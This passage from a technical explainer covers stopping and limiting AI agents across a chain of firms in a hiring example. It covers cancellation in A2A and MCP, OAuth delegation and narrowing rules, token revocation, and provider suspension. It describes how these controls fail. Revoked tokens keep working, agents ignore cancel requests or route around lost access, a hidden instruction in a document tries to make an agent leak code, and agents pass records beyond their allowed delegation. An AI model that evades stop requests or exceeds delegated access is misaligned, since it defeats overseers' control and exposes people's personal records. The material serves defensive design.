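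Cancelling is no more certain in MCP than in A2A. The server acknowledges the request and deals with it later, and the task can still complete. MCP makes this uncertainty easier to see because the acknowledgement is separate from the status "cancelled". In A2A, the reply to a cancel request is the task itself with its new state, so a developer can more easily mistake the reply for proof that the work has stopped.

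MCP has also dropped two features that would help an overseer. In an experimental version from November 2025, clients and servers declared support for cancelling separately, but the 2026 version has a single flag for tasks as a whole. The 2026 version also removed the command for listing tasks, because servers had trouble limiting each client to its own tasks. An MCP client that loses its reference to a running task can therefore no longer search for it, whereas an A2A client can.

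MCP has no separate status for authorization. A server that needs anything from the client, such as a missing date of birth, sets the task to "input required" and sends its question the next time the client checks. An overseer also has to be careful with "completed", since a task can have that status even when the tool returned an error as its result.

Stopping all work in the hiring chain may therefore take three requests: from the employer to the recruiting firm, from the recruiting firm to the screening firm, and from the screening firm's agent to its court-records tool. Any of the three can fail, and the employer sees only the reply to the first.

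### Stopping is not undoing

Even a cancellation that works everywhere only prevents further steps. By the time the hiring manager acts, the recruiting firm may have paid for six background checks and emailed the rejected candidate. The screening firm has her personal details. A report with the wrong conviction is in the recruiting firm's database, where its agent may find it again when the next employer asks for an engineer.

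Software can often completely undo an unfinished set of changes inside a single database, but it can't do this across three companies' systems and a candidate's inbox. Somebody has to take a new step that offsets the old one, which engineers call a compensating action. The screening firm can refund a fee, and the recruiting firm can delete the false report and write to the candidate to say that it made a mistake. Some of these steps restore the earlier position almost completely, but the letter does not, because the candidate may have accepted a worse job in the meantime.

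Compensation also requires a new task, because a canceled A2A task accepts no more messages. To have the candidate put back on the list, the employer's hiring agent has to send a new request, which can refer to the old task by its identifier. The recruiting firm's agent may refuse this request or fail to complete it. If the server has already deleted the old task, the agent may be unable to identify the candidate.

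Half-finished work can itself cause harm. Suppose the cancellation arrives when the screening firm has checked three of the six candidates. If the recruiting firm's software later processes the file and treats a missing report as a failed check, it will drop the other three, which is more people than the original mistake removed.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to halting a high-risk system in a "safe state". For a factory machine, that might mean the arm is still and the power is off. In the hiring chain, each company has its own idea of a safe state. The employer wants the vacancy to stay open with no rejections sent, and the recruiting firm wants all six candidates back on its list. The screening firm may consider it safest to delete everything it holds about people whose checks were cancelled. That protects their privacy, but it could also destroy the record with the two dates of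 birth, which the recruiting firm needs to correct its file.

No single company can put the whole chain into a safe state, so the firms have to work out beforehand what each will keep, delete and hold back when told to stop. They can make this easier by delaying irreversible steps and asking for a person's approval just before them. The recruiting firm could let its agent mark a candidate for removal at once but hold the rejection email for a day. Until the email goes out, anyone at the firm who spots a mistaken removal can put the candidate back by changing one entry.

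## Passing limited authority along the chain

A firm that may be unable to stop a remote agent in time can still limit what the agent can do. Suppose a records service in the hiring chain holds education, credit and court records, and opens them only to a prospective employer or someone acting for one. The hiring manager has an account with the service. The screening firm's agent needs court records for her vacancy, but she has never dealt with the screening firm.

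### Tokens instead of passwords

The crudest solution is to pass her password down the chain. Every agent could then do anything she can, including reading the credit records of people who applied for other jobs, and the records service couldn't tell the agents' requests from hers. To shut out the screening firm, she would have to change the password, which would also lock out her own agent.

OAuth 2.0, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may use your account, avoids this. The manager logs in to an authorization server, here the records service's login system, and approves a request. The server then gives her agent an access token, a digital credential that the agent sends with its requests instead of a password. The token has an expiry time and a scope, which lists what it permits. A scope limits what software may do for a user but doesn't define the user's own rights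 (Ibrahim and Li, 2026, *Overlaying Governance*). If the manager has no right to see court records, a token with "court records" in its scope won't give her agent access to them.

South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, think that delegating to an AI agent needn't differ much from letting a calendar application read your events. But they want the service receiving a request to be able to verify that it comes from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. An ordinary access token doesn't have to show that its user is an AI agent.

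### Recording who acts for whom

The manager's approval covers her own agent. The other agents in the chain need tokens too, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how software can trade one token for another. An agent sends the token it received to the authorization server, and may add a second token that proves its own identity. It can also state where it wants to use the new token and with what scope. The server then issues or refuses the new token according to its own policy.

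With impersonation, the new token identifies only the hiring manager, so the records service cannot distinguish the agent's requests from hers. With delegation, the token identifies her as the subject and the agent as the actor. Delegation is much better for oversight because the service's log then shows which software made each request.

For a longer chain, the server can nest one actor inside another. If all the agents have registered with the records service's authorization server, the screening firm's agent might hold this token:

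```
{
  "iss": "records-login",         // who issued the token
  "aud": "records-service",       // where it is valid
  "sub": "hiring-manager",        // on whose behalf
  "scope": "court-index court-files",   // what it permits
  "exp": 1796144400,              // until 17:00 UTC, 1 December 2026
  "act": {
    "sub": "screening-agent",     // who is acting now
    "act": {
      "sub": "recruiting-agent",  // who acted before
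      "act": {
        "sub": "hiring-agent"     // who acted first
      }
    }
  }
}
```

If the records service let the employer see the log, the employer would learn from such a token that a screening firm was involved. The nested names have little other use, because under RFC 8693 a service deciding whether to grant access must consider only the top-level entries and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so the records service can't refuse the request on the grounds that it distrusts the recruiting firm.

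The list may also be incomplete. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that RFC 8693 sets no common rules for preserving or validating the path through successive exchanges. Their draft proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the path they disclose and whether others can verify it. Firms will have commercial reasons to prefer one format over another, since the records service would learn from a full list which suppliers the recruiting firm uses.

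### The narrowing rule

A list of names doesn't limit what anyone can do. For that, each agent must pass on no more authority than it holds. Let P(n) be the set of permissions granted at hop n, t(n) the time they expire, and d(n) the number of further delegations allowed. Then the next hop must satisfy:

- P(n+1) ⊆ P(n), so it adds no permission
- t(n+1) ≤ t(n), so it lasts no longer
- d(n+1) = d(n) − 1, and no hop may follow once d(n) is 0

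Suppose the screening firm is busy, and its agent passes the first search to a smaller search firm's agent. That makes three hops.

| Step | Permissions | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring manager's own rights | Education, credit, court index, court files | No fixed time | Not applicable |
| Hop 1: employer to recruiting firm | Education, court index, court files | 18:00 | 2 |
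| Hop 2: recruiting firm to screening firm | Court index, court files | 17:00 | 1 |
| Hop 3: screening firm to search firm | Court index | 16:00 | 0 |

The search firm's agent can find out whether the court has a case under a candidate's name, but it can't open the file or bring in a fourth firm. This protects the people in the files, but it also keeps the agent from seeing the date of birth that would reveal a mistaken identity. Unless the screening firm's agent opens the file, nobody checks that date against the candidate's.

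Suppose the screening firm's agent breaks the rule by giving the search firm "education" as well as "court index". The records service receives a token for something the hiring manager is allowed to read. The search firm has only its own token, and the recruiting firm knows only what it passed on. The employer granted "education" at the first hop, so even a log of the access might look normal to its staff. Only the screening firm, which broke the rule, and the authorization server that issued both tokens can compare hop 2 with hop 3.

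RFC 8693 doesn't require the authorization server to make that comparison. The new token may be narrower than the old one, and its expiry "may be influenced" by the old one's, but both depend on the server's policy. The standard also defines no field for how many more delegations are allowed.

Comparing permissions is also hard. A server can't determine from the names alone that "court files" is more sensitive than "court index", and another firm may use "criminal check" for both. Ibrahim and Li note that any ordering of permissions from wider to narrower is specific to the field, so someone has to write it down for each field.

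An agent could also obey the rule while passing on all its permissions at every step. Tomašev and colleagues therefore say an agent should pass on only the permissions the sub-task needs. They add that it may need separate limits on which permissions it can grant, because an agent may be competent to use a permission without being able to judge who else should have it. In that case, it might have to consult an outside verifier before granting the permission.

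### Ways to enforce the rule

The authorization server can enforce the rule if every agent must request a new token from it at each hop. It receives the old token and the request together, so it could refuse to add "education". But the server must be reachable for every delegation, and its operator learns about every firm that asks. The server must also be able to identify the agents. In the usual procedure between companies, as AGNTCY describes it, somebody registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret. A recruiting firm with three agents and forty partners would need 120 registrations. A draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents would remove most of that work by letting an agent identify itself with a web address where it publishes its keys.

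Macaroons, a token design that Google researchers published in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting any server. The records service issues a token with a tag, computed from a secret key that only the service knows. To add a restriction such as "court records only", the holder computes a new tag from that line of text, using the old tag as the key:

T(n+1) = HMAC(T(n), restriction)

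HMAC is a standard keyed digest, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The holder passes on the restrictions and the new tag, and keeps the old tag. The next agent can add another restriction, but it can't delete "court records only" without the old tag. The records service recomputes the tags from its secret key and requires every restriction to hold, so an agent that adds "valid until 20:00" can't extend an earlier "valid until 17:00". Biscuit, a newer design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check the token without the issuer's secret.

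With either kind of token, the screening firm's agent can't add "education". But this protection applies only after someone has chosen the first set of permissions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that this choice may depend on a model. If the hiring agent wrongly includes credit records at the first hop, the token granting access to them will still be cryptographically valid.

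South and colleagues propose a signed delegation credential, in which a person authorises a specific agent and the service verifies the authorisation. Ibrahim and Li describe the proposal as an extension of OAuth, so companies could keep their existing login systems. Firms could extend the idea to a chain by having each agent sign a statement that names the next agent and its permissions. The records service could then compare hops 2 and 3 and detect the extra permission itself. But it would need a reliable key for every signer, and the firms in the middle would have to identify themselves to it.

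The limit on further delegations is the hardest part to enforce. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy, so the search firm's agent could give its token to a fourth firm without permission. Binding the token to a key that only the search firm's agent holds prevents the fourth firm from using it. Even then, the agent could request the court record itself and forward it to the fourth firm, which the delegation limit can't prevent.

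### Between separate login systems

So far, one authorization server has issued all the tokens. Companies usually run their own, and a server at the screening firm has no reason to accept a token from the recruiting firm's server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has nearly finished a standard for this. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, set out a procedure that firms repeat at each border. In the hiring chain, it would work like this:

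1. The recruiting firm's agent finds the screening firm's authorization server.
2. The agent trades the token it holds at its own firm's server for a signed grant addressed to the screening firm's server.
3. It presents the grant to the screening firm's server, which checks the signature and returns an access token.
4. It uses that access token to call the screening firm's agent.

The two servers must first establish trust, typically by exchanging public keys. The recruiting firm's server is supposed to check that the requested permissions don't exceed those in the original token. The screening firm's server receives only the grant, so it has to trust that the recruiting firm's server made this check.

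Either server can also add, change or remove details about the user and the permissions. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that removes a customer's account type before sending a grant to a payment company, which only needs the transaction limit. This is good for privacy, but the recruiting firm could also leave out the earlier actors, so that the chain would seem to begin with its own agent. In August 2026 the draft was queued for final editing, the last stage before publication.

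A related draft, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), is further from completion. It describes tokens that carry the user's identity and the authorization context from one service to the next inside a single trusted domain, not between companies. They could help the recruiting firm track a request among its own systems. The working group had reached consensus on the draft by August 2026 and planned to submit it for approval in December. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding two fields, one for the agent performing the action and one for the person or system that started it.

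McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the specifications don't yet have a consistent way to represent a delegated actor across different kinds of token, so the actor's name might be lost when one token is converted to another. *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) describes authgent, a public demonstration that implements both identity chaining and transaction tokens. The developer wrote the report, and a demonstration is weak evidence of how the drafts would work between real companies.

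### Authority for an agent and authority for a task

Even a correctly narrowed token may not identify the job it is for. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which belongs to an agent, from task-bound authority, which belongs to one piece of work. With standing authority, the screening firm's agent may read court files whether it is checking a candidate for this vacancy or doing something else. If its authority is task-bound, it may read them only for the task with a given identifier, and the permission ends with that task.

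AGNTCY's existing service handles standing authority. Administrators list the tools an agent may use, and the service checks the list at each call, so a change can take effect on the next call. For approvals, AGNTCY proposes a credential limited to a single task. It would also identify the person and the actors, be tied to a key that only the right agent holds, and include a structured description of the action.

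That description follows the Rich Authorization Requests standard (RFC 9396). A scope is normally a short label such as "court-files", but a rich request can specify the kind of permission, the action, the place and the kind of data. The screening firm's agent could ask to "read" a "court file" at the records service, and the service could add a field for the case number. The service can easily enforce that limit because each request it receives identifies the file.

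The screening firm can't do the same for an incoming A2A request. An Agent Card can list the permissions each skill requires, but the request names neither a skill nor an operation. AGNTCY says enforcement today happens at the tool server instead. By then the remote agent has accepted the task and may have worked on it for some time.

A language model could infer the operation from the message. Ibrahim and Li mention Potti's proposal for Intent-Based Access Control, in which a model turns the user's prompt into a list of permitted tools. The list supplies the missing names, but if the model misreads the prompt, it will set the wrong limits.

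Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read court files and send emails, but it should not email a court file to a stranger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations. But one firm's agent might read the file and another firm's agent, elsewhere in the hiring chain, might send the email, so neither firm's own history would include both actions.

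None of these checks would catch the original mistake. If the agent has confused two women, a token for the wrong woman's file can still be narrow in scope, unexpired and bound to the right task.

### A system that somebody has measured

Most of these proposals include no measurements. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, built and timed a system that stores each delegation as a database entry instead of writing it into a token. An entry might record that the hiring manager has delegated to an agent until 17:00. Whenever an agent tries to open something, the system checks for an unbroken chain of valid delegations leading back to a person who has the right to open it. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the item belongs to.

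For example, a document may contain a hidden instruction to publish a company's code. An agent with permission only to read documents may be fooled by the instruction, but the system refuses its attempt to reach the code. This works only if the system checks every attempt.

To measure how much agents slow the checks, Ibrahim and Li generated artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack, and tested each set with and without agents. In the largest set, with 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 entries, a typical (median) check took just under 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.3 without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as high as without agents, so a minority of checks were much slower. The comparison slightly disadvantages the version with agents, because a fifth of its operations were updates, while the version without agents handled only checks.

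A few extra milliseconds hardly matter for a background check that takes hours, so speed is probably not the obstacle. The design assumes one central trust domain, which is a harder problem because the employer, the recruiting firm and the screening firm would have to agree on who runs the database and let it record whom they hire. The test also used chains of at most three agents and measured speed, not how well the system stops a misbehaving agent. Ibrahim and Li support the design's correctness with a mathematical proof and a few manual checks.

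### When the receiving firm uses its own credentials

All these methods limit the authority that the employer passes on, but the receiving firm may not need that authority. RFC 8693 itself describes a service that uses its own credentials to call another service and only adds a note about whom it is acting for.

Suppose the screening firm pays for a commercial database that copies court records from many countries, and uses it instead of the records service. Its agent logs in with the firm's own account, which the firm uses for every client. The employer's token may still determine whether the recruiting firm's agent can order a check, but it doesn't affect what the screening firm's agent reads. Even if the employer limited its token to the court index for one hour, the screening firm's agent could still open every file in the commercial database.

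Many specialist agents will probably have access that their callers lack, because firms often hire a specialist for that access. One of Eon's specialist agents, for instance, holds production credentials that the assistant calling it should not have. A caller could trick such an agent into misusing its credentials, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem.

The receiving firm can apply the caller's limits to its own account. For each task, the screening firm could give its agent a temporary login that opens only the records the employer asked for. Ibrahim and Li's system similarly limits an agent within one organisation to what both the person's rights and the agent's current session permit. But the employer would find it hard to confirm that the screening firm restricts its agent this way. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet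 of Agentics*, warn that A2A's opaque execution makes it harder to verify an agent's work and to decide who is liable for it. Opaque execution also hides which account the agent used.

Much of what could go wrong in the hiring chain requires no authority from the employer. The recruiting firm's agent can drop a candidate from its own database or send her a rejection from its own email account without a token. The employer can restrict those actions only through its contract with the recruiting firm.

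## Withdrawing credentials to stop another company's agent

A request to cancel a task works only if the remote agent acts on it. Revocation, which means making a credential invalid before it expires, can work without the agent's cooperation because another party checks the credential. If the records service stops accepting the screening agent's token, the agent can't open another court file, even if it ignores every message and its task still shows "working".

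Withdrawing a credential stops an agent only if the agent needs that credential for its next harmful step and the service that checks the credential receives notice of the withdrawal in time. The overseer also has to reach somebody who can withdraw it. Unlike most overseers, the hiring manager has her own account with the records service, so she may be able to withdraw her approval there without asking the recruiting firm.

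She could easily withdraw the wrong credential. The employer also has a login with the recruiting firm, which lets the hiring agent send tasks to the firm. Closing that login would block new requests, but the search already running could continue, and the hiring agent could no longer check on it or ask the firm to cancel it.

### Letting a token expire

The simplest method is to wait for the access token to expire. But a long task can outlast its first token, so the authorization server often also issues a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. Waiting therefore works only if the server stops issuing new ones, and the agent keeps its access until the current token expires.

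Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay but make the work more vulnerable to outages. With five-minute tokens, an agent on an eight-hour search would have to renew its token 96 times, and an outage at the authorization server would soon interrupt the search.

Fast software can also do a lot before a time limit expires. An agent that opens one court file per second could open 3,600 in an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, proposes limiting the number of operations as well as the time. A token good for six files, one for each candidate, would limit the damage to six files even if the revocation arrived late. Someone has to count the operations, which is easy if one service checks every use of the token and harder if several do.

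### Revoking a token early

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) is the OAuth standard for withdrawing a token before it expires. A client, here an agent, sends a token to the authorization server, which checks that it issued the token to that client and then invalidates it. The screening firm's agent can revoke its own token this way, but the employer's agent can't use the same procedure to revoke that token.

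That restriction fits the standard's purpose. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind an app whose user logs out or uninstalls it, leaving behind a token that nobody needs, and were not, in general, trying to counter theft or abuse. An overseer facing an agent that won't stop has to rely on two other powers, which the standard mentions only in a note. The account holder may withdraw the approval behind the token, and the authorization server may invalidate tokens in response to a threat.

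How quickly a withdrawal takes effect depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, so the records service has to check with the issuer what each one permits. Others are self-contained: they carry their own permissions, and the service can accept or reject them without contacting the issuer. The service can therefore go on accepting a self-contained token after the issuer has marked it as revoked in its own database. Revoking such a token immediately would require a message from the issuer to the service, and in 2013 no standard defined one. For this reason, RFC 7009 requires servers to support the revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

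The server's replies are clearer than A2A's replies to a cancel request. A success reply means the token is invalid, whether the server just revoked it or it was already invalid. A "service unavailable" reply means the client must assume the token still exists, and another error means the server can't revoke that type of token. Even after a success reply, the revocation may reach some servers later than others.

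### Checking the token at each use

The records service can avoid relying on old information by asking the issuer about a token whenever an agent presents it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), published as RFC 7662, defines this exchange. The service sends the token to the authorization server, which must check, among other things, whether anyone has revoked it. The reply includes an "active" field that is either true or false.

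Asking every time is slow and adds load to the server, so the service may reuse earlier answers. If it keeps answers for five minutes, an agent may be able to use a revoked token for up to five minutes. Richer leaves the period to the system's designers and notes that they can turn this caching off in highly sensitive environments, which increases traffic.

Live checks are harder to set up between companies. The authorization server must require a login from any service that checks a token, so the two firms need an arrangement beforehand, and the issuer learns when and where agents use its tokens. The firms must also decide what happens when the authorization server is down. The records service can refuse all tokens, which halts every background check, or accept them, which lets revoked tokens keep working during the outage.

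When an authorization server reports that a token is inactive, its reply should not include the reason. This keeps the server's internal information from outsiders, but it also means the screening firm's agent can't tell whether its token simply expired or an overseer revoked it after losing confidence in the agent. The agent may then look for court records elsewhere to finish the job. An overseer who revokes a token should therefore tell the screening firm why.

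### Pushing the news to other firms

In the fourth method, the firm that knows about a withdrawal tells the others without waiting for them to ask. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how companies send each other security events. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific events, such as the end of a login session or a change to a credential. South says the framework lets revocations spread in near real time.

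For this to work, the sender must detect the problem and send the event, and the receiver must have subscribed to the sender's events. The receiver must then match the event to an agent or token in its own systems and decide how to respond. An event reports what has happened, and the receiver can ignore it. South also describes OpenID Provider Commands, an emerging protocol in which a login provider sends a direct instruction, such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular account's session at another service.

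| Method | Who must act | What delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The issuer, by refusing to renew | The rest of the token's lifetime |
| Revocation | The agent that holds the token, the account holder or the issuer | Servers that have not heard, or that accept self-contained tokens until they expire |
| Check at each use | The service that receives the token, and the issuer that answers | The time the service keeps an old answer |
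| Pushed event | The firm that sends it and the firm that receives it | Detection, delivery and the receiver's response |

These methods work without the agent's cooperation, but they depend on someone's login system working properly. They still have a considerable advantage over a cancel request, because a login system only has to check a token against a list, whereas an agent that has misinterpreted its job may also misinterpret an instruction to stop.

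### The longest delay over three hops

The delays can add up along a chain. In an illustrative version of the three-hop chain that ends with the small search firm, each hop has its own authorization server, which issues self-contained tokens that last 60 minutes and can't be renewed. Each server accepts any unexpired token from the previous hop without checking whether it has been revoked.

| Hop | Token issued | Token expires |
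|---|---|---|
| 1: employer to recruiting firm | 12:00 | 13:00 |
| 2: recruiting firm to screening firm | 12:59 | 13:59 |
| 3: screening firm to search firm | 13:58 | 14:58 |

The hiring manager withdraws her approval at 12:01. At 12:59 the recruiting firm's agent exchanges the first token, which has a minute left, for one with a full hour. The screening firm's agent does the same at 13:58. The search firm's agent can keep reading court records until 14:58, almost three hours after the manager withdrew her approval.

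More generally, let L1, L2 and L3 be the token lifetimes at the three hops, and let c be the time for which a service keeps an answer from a live check. The longest delay D is then:

- D = L1 + L2 + L3 = 180 minutes, if each token gets a full lifetime of its own
- D = L1 = 60 minutes, if no token may outlive the one it came from
- D = c, for example 5 minutes, if the final service makes live checks and the server that answers knows about the withdrawal

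The second limit is the expiry part of the narrowing rule. It is easy to apply because each server only has to compare two times when it issues a token, without contacting the other firms. The drawback is that a token issued at 12:59 would last one minute. For a longer search, the employer's server would have to keep issuing new tokens, and each firm would have to pass on the new expiry time. Having to renew access could help oversight, because all the delegated access would end within an hour if the employer stopped renewing it.

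The third limit depends on the condition about what information the server has. With three separate servers, the records service queries the last one, which may have received nothing from the employer. Each server could query the one before it, but if all three store answers for five minutes, the delays can add up to 15 minutes.

Refresh tokens can remove the limit. If the screening firm's server renews its agent's access without checking with the recruiting firm, the agent can keep working for days. All these figures start when somebody withdraws the approval, so they leave out the time a person needs to notice the problem and decide what to do.

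### When one firm doesn't pass the revocation on

If a single authorization server issued every token in the chain, it can find those that came from the manager's approval and invalidate them together. South notes that central token exchange simplifies revocation, though it slows down each delegation. But the standards don't guarantee that related tokens will be revoked together. Lodderstedt and colleagues largely leave that choice to the server's policy, and the token exchange standard, RFC 8693, leaves it to each implementation how revocations spread.

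With separate servers, the employer's server notifies the recruiting firm's server of the revocation, which should then invalidate its own tokens and notify the screening firm's server, and so on. If the recruiting firm doesn't pass the revocation on, the screening firm's agent keeps its access until its token expires, or longer if its server renews the token. Meanwhile, the employer's system shows that the revocation succeeded.

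The employer can't easily fix this itself. It may not know that the screening firm exists, and a server that follows RFC 7009 would refuse the employer's request to revoke the token because the token was issued to another client.

Cancellation also fails if a firm in the middle of the chain is broken or compromised, but an overseer who can reach the service at the far end can still revoke the credential there. The records service then refuses every token based on the manager's approval, even if a firm in the middle failed to forward the cancellation. The best place to revoke a credential is therefore the service that checks it. The employer could ask for this access when it signs the contract, since it may not have time during an incident to find out which services the chain uses.

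South warns that there is no clear, immediate way to spread a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents narrow by themselves. The problem is smaller for macaroons, because the service that issued the original token also checks the narrowed copies. If it stops honouring the original, every copy fails at the next use. With Biscuits, other services can do the checking, so the revocation would have to reach each of them. Withdrawing the original token also ends the checks on all six candidates, even when only one check has gone wrong.

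Even a complete revocation may not keep the agent out. The screening firm's agent is still registered with the records service and can request a new token, perhaps on behalf of another employer. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes an agent's identity and its rights. Inside a company, an administrator could delete the agent through SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across systems, and the login provider would then notify its partners through Shared Signals. In the hiring chain, the employer cannot delete the screening firm's agent. The records service can remove the agent's registration, but it would have to weigh one employer's complaint against the interests of the agent's other clients.

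### What revocation can't stop

Revoking credentials does not affect access the employer never granted, such as the screening firm's own account at a commercial database or the recruiting firm's control of its candidate list.

Revoking a credential also does not recover information. A court file that the screening firm has downloaded stays on its server, and its agent can read the file again, draw a conclusion from it or send it to someone else. In the mistaken-identity example, the harmful information is a single conviction, so if the manager revokes the token a minute after the agent has copied that record, she is too late to affect the report.

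Withdrawing a credential also doesn't stop work that no longer needs it. An agent that has already collected six files can spend the next hour comparing them without contacting the records service. If it has ordered a certified copy from a court, the order and the fee probably stand. Any promise the recruiting firm's agent has made to another candidate probably stands too.

A sudden loss of access can also leave a task half done. Xiong and colleagues point out that current agent protocols have no built-in way to clean up partial database updates when a workflow halts midway. An agent might mark a candidate as "under investigation" at the records service and then lose the token it needs to remove the mark.

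The order in which the overseer cancels the task and revokes the agent's credentials therefore matters. If she cancels first and revokes a few minutes later, a cooperative agent can use its credentials to clean up, but a harmful one keeps its access for those extra minutes. She should revoke first if an agent is leaking files, even though it then can't clean up. Cancelling first is better when the work is simply no longer needed, such as when a manager has decided not to fill a vacancy.

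### Suspension by the model provider

The provider of a hosted language model can stop an agent more bluntly, by refusing the repeated calls the agent makes to the model as it works. If the provider suspends the screening firm's account, the agent can't work out its next step, whatever other credentials it holds. Suspension would therefore interrupt the agent's use of the commercial database, which revocation by the employer can't stop.

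The provider has little basis for deciding when to withdraw credentials. It can see the text that the screening firm sends through the model, but not the employer's instructions to the recruiting firm or what happens to the report afterwards. To the provider, a background check on the wrong woman looks much like a check on the right one. A provider is more likely to notice an agent that writes malicious code or makes thousands of strange requests, because it can see these in the text or the traffic.

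Suspension also interrupts work other than the faulty task. If the screening firm runs all its work through one account, every client's background checks stop, along with any customer service or bookkeeping that uses the same model. The firm could reduce this damage by using a separate key for each client, which would let the provider block only one. Someone would still have to tell the provider which key the faulty task is using.

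The credential provider decides when to act, under its contract with the screening firm. The employer isn't a party to that contract and may not know which provider to call. If it finds the right one, it must persuade the provider's staff to cut off a paying customer based on a stranger's complaint. The staff have good reason to investigate first, since a company could easily use a false complaint to shut down a competitor. For an ordinary error in one person's file, the investigation would probably take longer than the hiring decision.

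The effect of suspension may not last, either. A firm can switch to another provider or run a model on its own servers, and ordinary software, such as a program that sends scheduled emails, needs no model. Suspension is better suited to an agent that is attacking other companies' systems, where interrupting the customer's business is clearly the smaller harm.

### Guidance from the OpenID Foundation and NIST

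South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation says that existing OAuth methods work well for agents that stay inside a single trust domain and finish their work while the user waits. The methods may be inadequate when agents work across companies, act with great autonomy or run for a long time. The paper calls revocation in delegation chains "largely unsolved". It points to Shared Signals, limits on the number of operations, and standard profiles that would make companies apply such tools consistently.

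In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has addressed the subject in two inquiries, one of which was a general request for information about securing AI agents. In its response, the OpenID Foundation (2026) drew partly on its earlier work and described a gap between what people expect of agents and what developers have implemented. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) associates Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and three other respondents with a call for verifiable agent identities, limited authority and "machine-speed revocation". Okta and Cloudflare sell products for controlling access, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Firms would need to define "machine speed" as a number before putting it in a contract, because revoking access within five seconds requires a different design from revoking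 it within five minutes.

The other inquiry comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out the plan in February and asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. They also asked whether an agent's permissions can change when its circumstances do, such as when it gains a new tool. The standards they are considering include OAuth, MCP and SCIM, and they describe SCIM as a possible way to revoke agent identities across systems. They don't list A2A or Shared Signals, although they invited suggestions for other standards. None of their questions concerns suspension by a model provider.

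The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk about the planned demonstration project. In a post based on the public comments, NIST says that many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity management for decades. But South considers de-provisioning a fundamentally different problem for agents, because they act at machine speed, cross company lines and can delegate their authority again. Both positions fit the hiring chain. The delay with self-contained tokens was already a known problem in 2013, but an app that a user forgot to uninstall did not hire other firms, as an agent can.

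A practice guide is still some way off. On its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE reports that a summary of the comments has been published and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"; the February paper used "AI".) The planned scope is also narrow. Booth and colleagues chose uses inside enterprises, where a company can keep more control over its agents and see more of what they do, and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The first guide could therefore help the recruiting firm manage its own agent, but probably not block an unknown agent from a search firm.

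## How fast errors spread between firms, and how fast people can react

The harm from a late cancellation or revocation depends on how much the agents do in the meantime. Suppose the screening firm installs a faulty update, and its agent starts matching court records to candidates by name alone, without comparing dates of birth. The agent completes four background checks a minute for the firm's various clients. The number of checks it completes before somebody stops it is:

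N = r × (t1 + t2 + t3)

r is the rate at which the agent acts, and the three times are how long people take to detect the fault, decide to stop the agent, and stop it. If a recruiter notices strange results after 40 minutes, managers need 15 minutes to decide, and an engineer needs 5 minutes to shut the agent down, then at 4 checks a minute N is 4 × 60, or 240 checks.

Most of those checks will be correct. If one check in fifty normally turns up a conviction and the fault raises that to one in ten, about 24 of the 240 reports will contain a conviction instead of about five, so roughly 19 people will have somebody else's record in their file. Detection takes up two-thirds of the hour, so halving detection time would avoid 80 checks, while halving the engineer's time would avoid only ten. Between firms, though, carrying out the stop can take longest, and in the three-hop revocation example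 it could take almost three hours.

### One call each, or two

The formula assumes a steady rate, but a single wrong message can also set off more and more work as it travels. Suppose each agent that receives the message takes one minute to act on it and call the next. In a linear chain each agent calls one other, so the error causes one new action a minute, and N after T minutes is simply T. If each agent calls two others, the number of new actions doubles every minute:

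N = 2 + 4 + … + 2^T = 2^(T+1) − 2

| Minutes before the stop | Each agent calls one other | Each agent calls two others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 62 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,097,150 |

One more minute of delay adds a single action in the linear chain. In the branching one it roughly doubles the total.

The branching model makes the extreme assumptions that every agent believes the error, acts on it and finds two agents that have not yet received it, and that no branch ever finishes its job. After eight minutes it requires 510 agents, more than the 310 public Agent Cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues collected from across the internet. In practice, most delegated work soon ends in a step such as a database lookup, many agents use the same suppliers, and budgets run out.

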